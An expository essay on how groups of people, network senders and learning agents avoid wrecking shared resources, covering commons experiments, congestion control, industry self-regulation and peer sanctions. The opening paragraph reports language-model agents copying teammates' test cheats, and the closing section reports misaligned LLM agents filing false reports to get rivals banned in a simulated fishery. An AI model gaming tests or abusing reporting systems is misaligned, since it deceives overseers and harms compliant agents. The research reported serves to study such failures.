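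Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most recent models in these experiments, never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This shows that a model that is careful by default can remain so despite bad examples, at least on programming problems with an explicit rule. It does not show that one company's models are consistently more careful than another's. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

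## Evidence from human groups and internet traffic control

In the collective-risk dilemma, the language models gave much the same amount whatever the risk, but people reacted strongly to it. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced the six-player version that the models later played. Their players were students, and each unit was worth €1. Five of ten groups met the target when failure carried a 90% risk of losing their savings. One of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

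Only the 90% condition tests whether people can reach a careful outcome that benefits them. When the risk is below one half, a group does better on average if nobody gives, so the groups at 10% had good reason to miss the target. At 90%, half the groups failed, even though their members knew the odds and the target and would have been much better off if they had succeeded. With only ten groups, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

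Each group played once, and the lottery came after the last round, so nobody could learn from a disaster. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that had failed might do better if they played again. That is plausible, but people find it harder to learn from losses that depend partly on luck. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* compared an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with repeated interdependent security games, in which players' choices affected only the probability of a loss. People cooperated much more when the payoffs were certain. One key reason was that players facing random losses reacted to whether they had just suffered one as well as to what their partner had done. Q-learners have a similar weakness, as the rare-disaster example showed.

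### When heavy use can destroy the resource

In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested groups of people sharing a resource that could be permanently destroyed. The more a group took in a round, the higher the chance of destruction, after which the group would earn nothing more from the resource. In one version, any use carried some risk, and even the equilibrium involved a substantial chance of destruction. Every group destroyed the resource, most quickly.

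The other version had a safe zone, a level of total use below which the resource could not disappear. Staying within it was an equilibrium and earned the group nearly as much as possible. Some groups came close to this outcome but did not settle there, and in general they went on to destroy the resource. *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probalistic Destruction*, a follow-up study, describes the destruction as rapid even with a safe zone.

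A group can destroy a resource of this kind without being very greedy. A group that accepts a 20% risk in every round has an 11% chance of still having the resource after ten rounds and a 1% chance after twenty. With a 5% risk, the chance after twenty rounds is still only 36%. A safe zone therefore protects a group only if its members stay inside it almost every time, which would be difficult for independent learners that keep exploring.

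Walker and Gardner's groups did much worse than Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who almost always avoided a known threshold in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. One likely reason is that the students could make pledges, while Walker and Gardner's groups could not communicate. The games also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much communication mattered.

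### Talk and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the effect of communication directly. Some groups could talk, some could fine one another, and some talked once and could then impose fines. The experiments used a common-pool resource with no random disaster. In each round, eight people divided tokens between the resource and an outside activity that paid 5 cents per token. The resource paid 23 cents per token, minus a quarter of a cent for every token that the whole group put in. If the group put in *X* tokens, its gain over the outside activity, in cents, was

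$$G = X\left(18 - \frac{X}{4}\right)$$

The group's gain is largest at a total of 36 tokens, or 4.5 per person, and falls to zero at 72. But at 36 tokens, each person can earn more by putting in extra tokens, because the others bear most of the resulting fall in the return. The equilibrium is 8 tokens per person, which gives the group 40% of the maximum gain.

Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises what groups earned in these and related experiments:

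| Tokens per person | What the group could do | Share of maximum gain | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Neither talk nor fine | 37% | |
| 10 | Talk before every round | Almost 100% | |
| 25 | Neither talk nor fine | −3% | |
| 25 | Talk before every round | 62% | |
| 25 | Fine one another | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| 25 | Talk once, then fine | 85% | 69% |

Talking did not change the payoffs, and nobody outside the group enforced its agreements. Members saw only the total use after each round, so they could not tell who had broken an agreement. Yet people took more than they had promised in only 5% of choices with 10 tokens and 13% with 25. When the total was too high, the others berated the unknown culprit, which was often enough to bring use back down. Talking helped people work out the best level of use, but that alone cannot explain why they mostly kept to their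 agreements, because each person could still gain by exceeding that level. They must also have cared about keeping a promise or about the others' anger.

Fines without talk were less useful. Groups used the resource more sensibly but spent so much on punishing one another that they were no better off. Some people who were fined took revenge on low users, whom they suspected of fining them.

In another experiment, Ostrom and her co-authors let six groups decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four groups that agreed on a limit and a set of fines then earned 93% of the maximum gain, while the two that made no agreement earned 56%. The gap may be partly because the groups that agreed were more cooperative from the start.

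Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that researchers have replicated the effects of talk and costly fines in various laboratory dilemmas. In a later experiment by Ostrom and other researchers, participants moved around a computerised resource collecting tokens, and talk again worked better than fines, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a collective-risk experiment in which messages about players' feelings and expectations improved results, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages helped well-meaning players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but did not change committed free riders.

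The groups that could not talk are the closest human equivalent to independent learners. Some participants told the researchers that they put more tokens into the resource if it had returned more than 5 cents per token in the previous round, and fewer if it had returned less. The return stays above 5 cents until total use reaches 72 tokens, the point where the group's gain disappears. So a rule that seems sensible to each person leads the group to waste everything the resource could have added. The rule also explains why use repeatedly rose until returns collapsed, then fell. Ostrom describes simulations by Peter Deadman in which software agents with similar rules of thumb produced the same swings and similarly poor earnings.

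This result should carry over to software that chooses options by their average return, at least when the damage shows up in every round. The benefits of talking are less likely to carry over, because a simple Q-learner cannot make promises or feel guilty about breaking them. Language-model agents can at least exchange messages, and warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating in Vaid's networks.

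### How internet senders slow down

Internet traffic control seems to show that software can protect a shared system without promises or fines. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) traced this and later "congestion collapses" to the software that sent the data.

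That software divides data into packets and waits for the receiver to acknowledge each one. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, it sends the packet again. Packets on a busy network wait in queues, so their acknowledgements arrive late. Jacobson calculated that the recommended timer could handle loads only up to about 30% of capacity. Above that, senders treated delayed packets as lost and sent them again, which lengthened the queues and delayed more packets. In one test of the old software, only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data, and some of the data crossed the network five times.

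Nobody gained from these extra copies, so the collapse was not caused by selfish users ruining a commons. In a revision of the paper that November, Jacobson and Karels (1988) wrote that network gateways were commonly dropping 10% of incoming packets, and that much of the cause was how programmers had implemented the rules for sending data.

Jacobson and Karels improved the timer and changed how much each sender transmits. A sender's window is the number of packets it may have in transit at once. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats this as a sign of congestion and halves its window. Otherwise, it raises the window by about one packet per round trip, the time it takes for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return.

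Suppose senders A and B share a link that can handle 23 packets per round trip. A starts with a much larger window. Leaving out the special procedure for restarting after a loss, and assuming that both senders lose a packet whenever the total exceeds 23, their windows change as follows:

| Round trips completed | A's window | B's window | Total | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 6 | 24 | Both lose a packet and drop to 9 and 3 |
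| 6 | 15 | 9 | 24 | Both drop to 7.5 and 4.5 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 24 | Both drop to 6.75 and 5.25 |

Halving both windows halves the gap between them, while adding one packet to each leaves the gap unchanged. The senders therefore approach equal shares, even though neither knows the link's capacity or how much the other is sending. If B stops sending, A's window keeps growing until A has used the spare capacity.

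The rule works partly because senders get unusually good warnings of congestion. A lost packet does a sender little harm, and the sender usually finds out long before the whole network is in trouble. It gets another chance to adjust on the next round trip. Agents get no such warning on the power-supply rack or in the rare-disaster example.

The rule has also needed little policing because it came with the software. Jacobson and Karels built it into Berkeley Unix, an operating system whose networking code many other systems adopted. Few users have had reason to change how their computer sends packets. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* credits algorithms of this kind with much of the internet's success.

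### When senders choose for themselves

Jacobson's senders adjust their windows from experience, but they do so by a rule that a programmer chose to protect the network, and they follow it even when another rule would get their own users more data. The internet is therefore good evidence that simple local rules can keep a shared system stable, but weak evidence that selfish learners would discover those rules or keep following them.

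The example shows why a selfish sender might break the rule. If both senders follow it, their windows eventually move between 6 and 12 packets, averaging 9. If A ignores losses and keeps its window at 18, only B slows down. B's window then moves between 3 and 6, so A's average doubles and B's halves. If both senders keep their windows at 18, they put 36 packets into a link that can handle 23, and the link drops more than a third of them. Jacobson estimated that losing even 12% of packets cuts a sender's throughput by 60%, so both would probably do worse than by following the rule.

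A can also gain an advantage without breaking the rule on any one connection. If A opened three connections while B had one, A would get about three quarters of the link, because the rule divides the link equally among connections rather than among users.

Akella, Seshan and colleagues, in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), studied what would happen if every sender chose how fast to increase the amount of data it had in transit, and how sharply to cut it, solely to maximise its own throughput. With the older method of recovering from losses, selfish choices left the network reasonably efficient. That method often forced a sender that lost several packets at once to stop and wait, so a sender that caused too much congestion hurt itself. Newer software can repair several losses at once, which removed much of a sender's private reason to be careful. With this software,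 selfish choices made the network very inefficient.

The network's equipment also affects this incentive. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* argues that the outcome of selfish sending depends crucially on how the switches that forward packets share their capacity. If all packets wait in one queue, A's extra packets delay B's. They mostly delay A's own traffic if each sender has its own queue and the switch serves the queues in turn. Neither sender needs to become less selfish, but whoever runs the switches has to choose separate queues.

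Large companies now choose their own sending rules, so the internet is a better test of selfish behaviour than it was in 1988. Google's BBR algorithm sets its rate from measured speed and delay, and its first version did not halve its window when a packet was lost. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware et al., 2019) explains why a single BBR connection could take about 40% of a link even when competing with up to 16 connections that slowed down after losses. Google may not have designed BBR to take more than its share, but companies that want faster downloads have a reason to adopt it regardless of its effect on others.

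This advantage need not lead every sender to switch. In *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-Dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) found that BBR's advantage shrinks as more connections use it. They predict a stable mixture of BBR and Cubic, an older algorithm that slows down after losses, in which no sender would get more data through by switching. This mixture would be an equilibrium among selfish senders and wouldn't require them all to follow one considerate rule. But the prediction only covers how the two algorithms share capacity, and both already include some form of congestion control. It doesn't show that senders would keep the network stable if they could also choose to have none.

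### Industries that share a reputation

Companies can also endanger one another without sharing any equipment. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. A firm that cut back on safety saved money but put every other firm's reputation at risk.

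In 1989, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than a hundred management practices but did not set pollution limits. Each firm chose its own targets and reported its own progress, and no outsider had to check the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

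King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that were larger, better known or dirtier than their competitors were more likely to be members. They found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster.

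Dirtier firms might have found it harder to improve whether or not they joined, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected for the choice to join. They relied on the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants, so local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead the firm to join without directly changing emissions from its plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that the programme did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%, slightly more than the average plant's yearly reduction. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the firm's other plants, which may not always be true.

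The researchers found no benefit from the programme after accounting for differences between the firms and their plants, although during the 1990s this measure of pollution fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants, compared with 2.6% at other plants. But neither study measured the risk of major accidents, which had led to the programme. Such accidents are too rare to compare between firms, and a plant can release less pollution in normal operation without becoming less likely to explode.

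According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify.

The American nuclear industry had a stronger form of self-regulation. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, inspects members' plants and presses them to fix problems. King and Lenox note that the institute had twice given its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Plant owners therefore had reason to listen to their peers even when the regulator was not involved. Because central enforcement backed this peer pressure, the example cannot show that peer pressure would be enough without it.

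The contrast between the two industries also does not show how much the regulator contributed, because there are fewer nuclear operators than chemical firms and they all run the same kind of plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm usually joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no similar non-members to compare them with. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public already considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Results from those industries may not apply to firms that face less public pressure.

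Fisheries and irrigation systems run by their users provide more encouraging cases, but they have similar limits as evidence. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom explains that her team screened over 500 case studies and kept those with enough information about the users, their rules and the state of the resource, which left 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. The sample is not random, since researchers are more likely to study a long-lasting arrangement than one that failed within a few years. Every self-organised system in the sample also had active monitoring and local penalties for breaking the rules. These cases therefore support the claim that users can enforce care among themselves, but not the claim that care will last without enforcement.

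The collection does allow one comparison with outside control. Ostrom reports that 18 of the 25 irrigation systems managed by farmers (72%) performed well. For those run by government agencies, she gives two inconsistent figures, seven out of twelve (58%) and 40%. With so few systems, the difference between 72% and 58% could easily be due to chance. Even a larger difference might have arisen because governments took on the bigger or more difficult systems.

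## Sanctions the agents apply to one another

The farmers and fishers in Ostrom's cases kept one another careful by watching for breaches and penalising them. Independent learners could do the same only if they learned both to respond to sanctions and to impose them. They can learn to respond fairly easily, because a sanction changes the agent's own reward. Learning to impose sanctions is harder, because doing so reduces the sanctioning agent's own reward and mostly benefits others.

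### Withdrawing care

The lightest sanction is to stop being careful towards an agent that has been careless. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues analyse two agents that meet repeatedly and remember what both did last time. A careful act lowers an agent's own payoff by *c* and raises the other agent's by *b*. The environment never changes, so only the partner's reaction can make care worthwhile.

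One rule that learners can settle on is called win-stay, lose-shift. An agent following it is careful if both agents did the same thing in the last round, and careless if they did different things. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, so each agent earns 4 per round while both are careful. An agent that is careless once earns 5. Because the two acts differed, both agents are careless in the next round and earn nothing, and then both return to care. The careless act gained 1 and lost 4 a round later, so care is better if γ is above 0.25. In general, the rule is stable under learning when

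$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

If care is worth no more than twice what an agent gives up to take it, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. With the values above and a discount factor of 0.999, simulated agents that started out careless reliably learned the rule.

Grim trigger, under which one careless act permanently ends care, needs only γ > *c*/*b*, or 0.2 here. But agents that explore will eventually set it off by accident, and Geng and colleagues show that it becomes unstable when agents are patient and explore little. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last act, isn't stable at all. A patient agent does best against it by always being careful, even after its partner has been careless, because retaliating would provoke more retaliation. But an agent that never retaliates gives its partner no reason to be careful.

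In this game, withdrawing care hurts only the partner. When the risk is shared, it endangers everyone, including the agent that imposes the sanction. An example is the invented collapse game from the section on the mathematics of learning, with a loss of 5 per period after a collapse, a 10% chance of recovery and a discount factor of 0.7. If both agents are careless for one period as a punishment, each immediately loses 2. The 20% chance of collapse lowers each agent's expected later payoffs by another 2.65. The punisher therefore loses 4.65, as much as the offender.

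Larger groups make this worse. If ten agents share the same total danger, each careless agent adds 2 percentage points to the chance of collapse. If nine agents stop taking care in order to punish the tenth, they add 18 points, nine times what the tenth added. An observer also can't tell whether an agent is being careless to punish another or for its own gain, so one punishment may set off more. If a collapse is permanent, the group may not survive the first punishment.

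### Reputation

Agents can avoid this problem by punishing one another without taking less care themselves. For example, if they also trade or do favours for one another in pairs, they can refuse to deal with an agent that has a bad record without making the shared system less safe.

Geng and colleagues model such dealings in a population where partners keep changing. Each agent has a good or bad reputation, which its partner sees with probability *q*. Partners treat an agent whose reputation they cannot see as good. Helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. Agents can learn to help only partners they believe to be good, and this behaviour is stable when

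$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}$$

In the simulated case, an agent loses 1 by helping and gains 5 when helped, and *q* is 0.9. An agent that refuses a good partner saves 1. In the next round, its new partner sees the bad reputation 90% of the time and refuses to help, an expected loss of 4.5. Helping is therefore better if γ is above 0.22. If partners saw reputations only 30% of the time, the expected loss would be 1.5 and γ would have to be above 0.67. Below 20%, the expected loss would be less than the 1 saved, so refusing would be better however patient the agent was.

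Reputation could protect a shared system only if carelessness there hurt an agent's standing in its other dealings, which goes beyond this model. Someone would also have to see which agents were careless. When a breaker trips on the power-supply rack, each chip's agent learns that too many others sprinted but not which ones.

This way of assigning reputations is also flawed, because an agent that refuses to help a bad partner gets a bad reputation even though it was only enforcing the rule. Geng and colleagues show that eight more elaborate norms, which biologists already knew from work on evolution, avoid this by basing reputation partly on whom the agent refused. When reputations are almost always visible, all eight can sustain cooperation if γ > *c*/*b*.

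It is less clear whether learners would find such behaviour unaided. Geng and colleagues' agents at first refused everyone and then learned to help good partners, but their refusal of bad partners was built in. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which independent Q-learners failed to cooperate even with a central reputation scheme that theory had predicted would work.

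### Who pays to punish

A fine can penalize the offender without endangering the shared system, but somebody has to impose it. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of punishment in a public goods game with five players. Each player can put 1 unit into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so it would keep 0.4 more by withholding, and any fine above 0.4 for withholding makes contributing the better choice.

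In their main test, a player who fines another 0.7 also loses 0.7. If the fine makes the offender contribute in the next round, the punisher gains 0.6, which is less than it lost, so it profits only if the effect lasts at least two rounds. The other three players gain the same 0.6 per round without losing anything, so each would rather let someone else punish. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because enforcement is itself a public good and agents have the same reason to leave it to others as they had to be careless.

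One way to get agents to punish offenders is to punish those that don't. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that this can go on forever, because someone must then punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers. A group can stop the regress by having its members pay into a fund for fines before the game starts. The group can then see who has not paid even before anyone commits an offence, but such a fund is a step towards central enforcement.

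Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by building in the willingness to punish. Each of their agents has a detector, a neural network that learns which acts by another agent most reduce its own reward. A fixed formula then sets larger fines for worse acts and makes the agent punish less often if its earlier fines didn't reduce the offences. The agent learns how to act in the game, but not whether punishing is worthwhile.

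With this formula in place, all five players contributed whenever the fine per punisher was at least 0.3, even if the punisher lost 1.4 by imposing it. But ordinary independent learners given only an extra punishing action often failed to cooperate in the more complex games Tang and colleagues tried. In one of those games, where two agents collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, removing the detector cut the pair's reward from 24.6 to almost nothing.

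The detector's task would be much harder if the shared risk were a rare disaster. When one agent takes the wrong coin, the other loses 2 points every time, so the detector gets immediate feedback. If a careless act causes a loss only once in a thousand rounds, the agent has hardly anything to learn from, and it would probably attribute the loss to whatever the others happened to be doing at the time.

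### Partners, bystanders and rivals

Dasgupta and Musolesi studied learning agents that could punish their own partner (direct punishment), punish another agent for what it did to a third (third-party punishment), or both. In some populations, agents also had reputations and could choose their partners. Direct punishment increased cooperation and was more effective when combined with reputation and partner choice. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and populations with both kinds reached the highest level of cooperation in the fewest episodes.

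Populations with direct punishment earned significantly more in total. But punishment reduces the payoff of both the punisher and the target, so a group can cooperate more and still be worse off. This happened to Ostrom's laboratory groups when they could fine one another but not talk.

Reputation and partner choice can help with the second-order problem, since an agent known for punishing offenders may attract better partners. But when agents compete for partners, they also have a reason to punish careful rivals, because fining a rival can make the punisher look better by comparison. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that many earlier studies ruled this out by allowing agents to punish only defectors, which makes peer punishment look safer than it is.

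### Learning what the group punishes

An agent could also learn from other agents' sanctions which acts to punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that do this from a public record. Whenever one agent was close enough to punish another, the record included what the first agent saw and whether it punished. Each agent trained a classifier on the record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent had been doing. The agent received a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it did not.

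The agents played two games. In one, they plant and eat red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so all the agents gain if everyone plants the same colour, but half prefer red and half prefer green. In the other game, apples grow only if agents clean up mainly one of two kinds of pollution. Agents can free-ride in both games by eating while others work. Each agent's colour shows what it last did, so free riders are easy to spot.

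An agent hit twice by the punishing beam in a short time lost 10 points and was out of the game for 25 steps. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners, even after counting their losses from being punished. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from better-targeted punishment rather than less of it. Ordinary learners often used the beam simply to get rivals away from food.

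The bonus solves the second-order problem, but it exists only in the agent's training. A developer who removed it would have an agent that spends its time eating while others enforce the norm. The method is therefore a doubtful fit for agents built by competing companies, the case Vinitsky and colleagues have in mind when they give self-driving cars as an example. The public record is less essential. Groups whose agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still did better than groups of ordinary learners, though not as well as groups with the full record.

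The classifier also had to stop learning at some point. When Vinitsky and colleagues let it continue, the group's earnings rose early in training and then fell. They suggest that agents may have kept punishing workers by accident after most free-riding had stopped, so the classifier learned that the group disapproved of work. Alternatively, the classifier may have lost the ability to recognise free-riding once few examples remained. Either problem would be serious around a shared risk, because successful enforcement makes offences rare there too.

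Tang and colleagues later tried the method in their two-agent coin game, with worse results. Both agents ended up punishing everything the other did, which earned them the bonus for punishing in line with the norm, and they never learned to collect coins. The test was unfavourable because each agent was predicting the disapproval of a single opponent instead of a group. Still, it shows what can happen when the reward for enforcing a rule is worth more to an agent than what the rule protects.

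### When the rule itself is bad

This process doesn't favour good norms over bad ones. If agents in the berry game happened to plant blue early on and punished those that didn't, the classifier learned to label planting blue as approved. Some groups then settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, and agents that planted another colour risked punishment.

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which every agent must apply the group's table of rewards and punishments. With the right table, sanctions in this model can steer learning in any direction, so a group could also use them to enforce carelessness. Yaman and colleagues found useful norms by changing the table at random and keeping changes that raised the group's average payoff. This method requires someone to compare results under different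 norms, and a group with only one shared system may suffer the disaster while trying out a bad norm.

Rules with no purpose can still be useful. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, using a world with 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry becomes worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it hard for agents to work out which berry poisoned them.

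Köster and colleagues compared groups with no rule, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. When an agent broke a taboo, the environment marked it with a colour that only the other agents could see. Agents could punish one another with a beam that took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. The punisher received those 35 points, for a net gain of 15, only if the target was marked.

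The taboo on the poisonous berry helped agents because they learn much more easily from punishment soon after eating it than from poison that takes effect 100 steps later. Adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved results in the middle stages of training. With more berries forbidden, there were more offences, so agents got more practice at finding and punishing offenders. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already proposed a related benefit, that pointless rules give members more chances to see whether their group still enforces its rules. If these rules have no downside, groups with more of them earn more.

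The poison harms only the agent that eats it, so this is not a shared-risk game. However, agents facing a shared risk also struggle to learn from delayed losses, and quick punishment for a careless act could help them in the same way. But the experiment leaves out most of what makes peer enforcement difficult. The environment's rules define what is forbidden, identify every offender without error and reward punishment. Because an agent earns 15 points for each offence it punishes, it also has no incentive to prevent offences.

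### Many local bodies or one global one

Agents can share the cost of punishment by paying into an institution that fines offenders for them. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares one institution for a whole population with a separate one for each small group. In its collective-risk dilemma, 100 agents meet in groups of four. Contributing costs an agent a tenth of its endowment, and a group needs three contributors to be safe.

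Some contributors, called punishers, also pay 0.03 towards an institution. If there are enough punishers, every defector under that institution loses 0.3. The global institution needs 25 punishers among the 100 agents, while a local institution needs one in its group of four.

| Risk of loss if a group misses its target | Groups that met the target, global institution | Groups that met the target, local institutions |
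|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At a risk of 0.2, an agent that contributes always gives up more than it can expect to save, unless there are fines. Its contribution decides whether its group is safe at most 44% of the time, so it prevents an expected loss of at most 0.089 and costs 0.1. Agents therefore contribute only if fines make them. At a risk of 0.5, the risk is usually enough to make agents contribute without fines, and the type of institution hardly matters.

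The global institution does nothing until it has 25 punishers, so payments from a smaller number have no effect. If the number of punishers rises past 25 by chance, fines quickly eliminate defectors. Punishers then still pay 0.03 for an institution that has nobody left to fine, while ordinary contributors don't. Punishers gradually disappear, the institution collapses, and defectors return.

A local institution needs no such coordination, because one punisher can protect its own group. If everyone else contributes, a defector saves 0.1 but faces a fine of 0.3 whenever at least one of its three partners is a punisher. Defecting stops being worthwhile once punishers make up about 13% of the population. Even below that share, some groups still have working institutions.

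This advantage depends heavily on a local institution needing only one punisher in its group of four. If it needed two, defecting would stop being advantageous only when about 39% of the population were punishers, more than the global institution requires. Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same 25% requirement for both kinds of institution, but that means one punisher for a local institution and 25 for the global one.

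How agents adjust their behavior matters even more for independent learners. In that game, a punisher earns 0.03 less than it would by contributing without paying for the institution, whatever the others do. Agents in the model copy one another, and such a small difference barely affects whom they copy. A punisher that compares itself with an ordinary contributor switches 54% of the time, and an ordinary contributor makes the opposite switch 46% of the time. An independent learner with accurate payoff estimates would detect the difference and stop paying. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that neither kind of institution is robust to free-riding.

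The groups also bear separate risks, as in Santos and Pacheco's earlier model. If they shared a single system instead, a local institution's fines would still give its members a reason to be careful, because when the risk is low, members respond to the fines rather than the danger. But the system would be safe only if most groups had an institution.

*Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to include rewards. At a risk of 0.2, 99.87% of groups met their target when local institutions gave every contributor a reward of 0.3 instead of fining defectors. With a global institution, almost no groups met their target under either rewards or fines.

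The success of local rewards is less impressive than it looks because the institution can hand out far more than it collects. If one member pays 0.03, the institution gives 0.3 to each of up to four contributors, or 1.2 in all. That member gets back ten times what it paid, so paying for the institution is no longer a sacrifice. Sun and colleagues place no limit on the budget and do not say where the extra money comes from. In another version, the institution could hand out only what members had paid in, multiplied by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, almost no group met its target, whatever the mix of rewards and fines. Rewards worked better than fines when the factor was higher, but groups that have to fund their own institutions are unlikely to get such a large multiplier.

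Berkes, in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, concludes that institutions at different levels need to work together to manage real commons, and that neither purely local nor purely higher-level management works well alone. For a system that all the agents share, this combination seems more plausible than leaving everything to local bodies.

### Reports and bans in a simulated fishery

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report one another for breaking rules. One of the three test environments was a fishery, where 4 to 20 agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish and each could take up to 100 per round. The stock regrew fastest at half capacity, by 225 fish per round, so 20 agents could sustainably take about 11 each per round. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code for fisheries, required agents to fish sustainably and report their catches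 honestly.

Half the agents in each group were "good" and half were "bad". Some bad agents were models trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Others were told to win at all costs, and some of these were also given a hint or an order to misuse the reporting system. Under the simplest enforcement rule, any report permanently removed the agent it named.

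In the fishery, bad agents (those with the harmful training) broke the rules more often than good agents but filed mostly accurate reports, so they were removed faster. In the other two environments, where agents competed for social-media votes or chatbot users, bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. An agent competing for votes benefits from removing any rival, whereas a fisher gains most by removing those who take too many fish.

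That incentive did not always keep reports honest. Agents told only to win reported others in the fishery indiscriminately, and enforcement removed most agents within three rounds, before overfishing could destroy the group. Removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else, much as Perolat and colleagues' harvesters gained by shooting one another.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of making reports harder to abuse. In all of them, a small language model checked reports against the rules:

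- "Checked" removed the target only if the checker confirmed the report.
- "Backfire" also removed the reporter if the checker rejected the report.
- "RepVote" gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports and sent a case to the checker only when the combined scores of those reporting an agent were high enough.
- "EscRepVote" worked in the same way, but gave each further false report more weight in the score than the last.

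The escalating penalty prevents agents from hiding false reports among true ones. Every agent starts with a score of 0.67. After ten true and ten false reports, an agent's score is still 0.52 under RepVote. Under EscRepVote, it falls to 0.07 if the first false report counts three times as much as a true one.

The next table gives the results for the fishery. A score of 1 means enforcement was no better than removing agents at random, and a higher score means it removed more rule-breakers for each compliant agent removed by mistake.

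| Enforcement rule | Bad agents with harmful training | Told to win at all costs | Given a hint to misuse reports | Told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

Checking reports was not enough when agents were instructed to abuse the system, because false reports carried no penalty. Backfire handled those agents best but also removed good agents for honest mistakes. EscRepVote was the most dependable across all three environments, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 tests.

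These scores measure whether enforcement removed the right agents, not whether the remaining agents fished more carefully or how many fish were left. Permanent bans can protect a system by removing careless agents, but they give those agents no chance to learn. The peers' only part in enforcement was supplying reports, while the platform ran the checker, kept the scores and carried out every ban.

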